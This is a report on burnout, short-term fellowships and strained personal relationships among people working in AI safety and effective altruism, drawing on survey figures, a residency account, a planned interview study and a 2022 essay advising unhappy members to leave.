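MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni are still in the field, possibly because they like the work. However, many of them move from one temporary position to another. In a dataset of 647 alumni from nine AI safety and governance fellowships, 21.5% had done more than one fellowship. MATS also followed 18 people for five months after their extended training. Six were doing independent research, four were in doctoral programmes, three worked at established organizations and three were unemployed. Researchers who move this often keep needing references, even if they never depend on one employer for long.

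In 2026 Clearer Thinking, an organization founded by Spencer Greenberg, ran an anonymous survey on the psychological difficulties of working on problems such as AI safety, animal welfare and pandemics. It invited both people doing such work and people who had stopped, and about 80 answered. Greenberg discussed the results in an interview with Rodriguez (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Of the respondents, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, 59% reported burnout, 32% reported loneliness or isolation, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

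People with psychological difficulties are the most likely to answer a survey about them, so these percentages are probably too high for the field as a whole. One reader compared them with surveys of early-career academics, 51% of whom had considered leaving because of work-related mental health problems. Long hours, short contracts and competition for status may explain much of the strain in both fields. Another reader replied that AI safety has more money than academia and should be doing better.

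### Asking families and old friends

A university organizer who spent the summer of 2026 on a residency at Constellation in Berkeley saw a fair amount of burnout there. One resident arrived with plenty of contacts and was fairly sure of making a major life change to work in the field, but burned out quickly and went back towards a more conventional career. Workload didn't seem to be the whole reason. The resident already found it hard to separate work from private life, and people in Berkeley talked about AI safety over lunch, at home and at parties. One of the organizer's colleagues was bothered to find that he had picked up other people's gestures and way of speaking so noticeably that somebody could tell whom he had been listening to.

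The organizer enjoyed the summer and was mostly glad of its influence, but thought the field put much more effort into recruiting people than finding out what happened to them afterwards. A programme can count the 30 people who finish a fellowship more easily than it can notice that one of them has a bad manager or has stopped calling old friends.

To learn more, the organizer planned a project through SPAR, the part-time research programme. Interviewers would ask people in AI safety how their work had affected their relationships with relatives, partners, friends and former colleagues, and about particular events, such as a conversation that went badly or the time they explained a career change. Where possible, they would then interview the relatives and friends too. A mother may believe that AI is dangerous and still think her son was foolish to drop out of university, so the interviewers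 would need to ask about those opinions separately.

These people knew the worker before he joined, so unlike his newer friends, they can compare him before and after. But the worker will probably have to put the interviewers in touch with them, and he is unlikely to suggest a friend who no longer speaks to him. The study could therefore miss the worst breaks, much as the EA Survey misses unhappy leavers. The organizer said that mostly healthy relationships in the first ten interviews would be a reason to worry less. The project was still recruiting interviewers in August 2026, and no findings were available by early December.

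### One person who was drawn back and one who advises leaving

One person who now works on AI safety credits the effective altruism community with sustaining their interest. They had spent three years in an unrelated job, with no close friends who cared about effective altruism, and were becoming more interested in start-ups and finance. The EA Forum and two online conferences kept them in touch with the community. When they went back to university, the student group's leader invited them to a reading group with weekly dinners. A few months later they left a part-time job at a start-up to work on AI safety, which they think would have been much less likely without the community. They say they once deferred far too much to others about which causes matter. They think they have improved, but say they may just have lost the ability to think independently.

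Friendship helped recruit this person, and they are glad it did. They already had friends and a career elsewhere, so the dinners added to their life without replacing much of it.

*If you're unhappy, consider leaving* is a 2022 essay by someone who had left the movement for a while and come back. The author thinks the movement is great but sees many persistently unhappy people in it. The essay advises them to keep giving to charity if they have pledged to, but to stop relying on the organized movement for friends, income or self-respect. That means making local friends who talk about other things and getting an ordinary job.

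The author had often seen people grow nervous about criticizing the movement because they hoped to earn a living from it. Someone who is struggling in the Bay Area after a few internships, and has never applied for a job outside the network, can't easily tell whether she believes in the work or is afraid to leave. A parent in Omaha with a steady job can be much surer of wanting one of the same jobs. In the cost formula, the author's advice is to raise *a* before deciding what to think.

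Some readers wondered whether anyone's whole life revolved around effective altruism. One, who worked for an EA organization but didn't need the income and had mostly outside friends, said that by the essay's definition basically everyone they knew in the movement had already left. Another worried that if dissatisfied people followed the essay's advice, the movement would lose the members most likely to challenge it. That would be a real loss to the group, but it would be unfair to ask an unhappy person to stay for the sake of other people's debates.

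A more practical objection was that coming back may be harder than the author thinks. A returning member might have missed a lot of discussion, feel awkward about reappearing, and have a new job in another city. The author had found the missed discussion and the awkwardness easy to deal with, and replied that the new job was partly the point, because someone with a secure life elsewhere can decide whether to return without needing anything from the people in the group.
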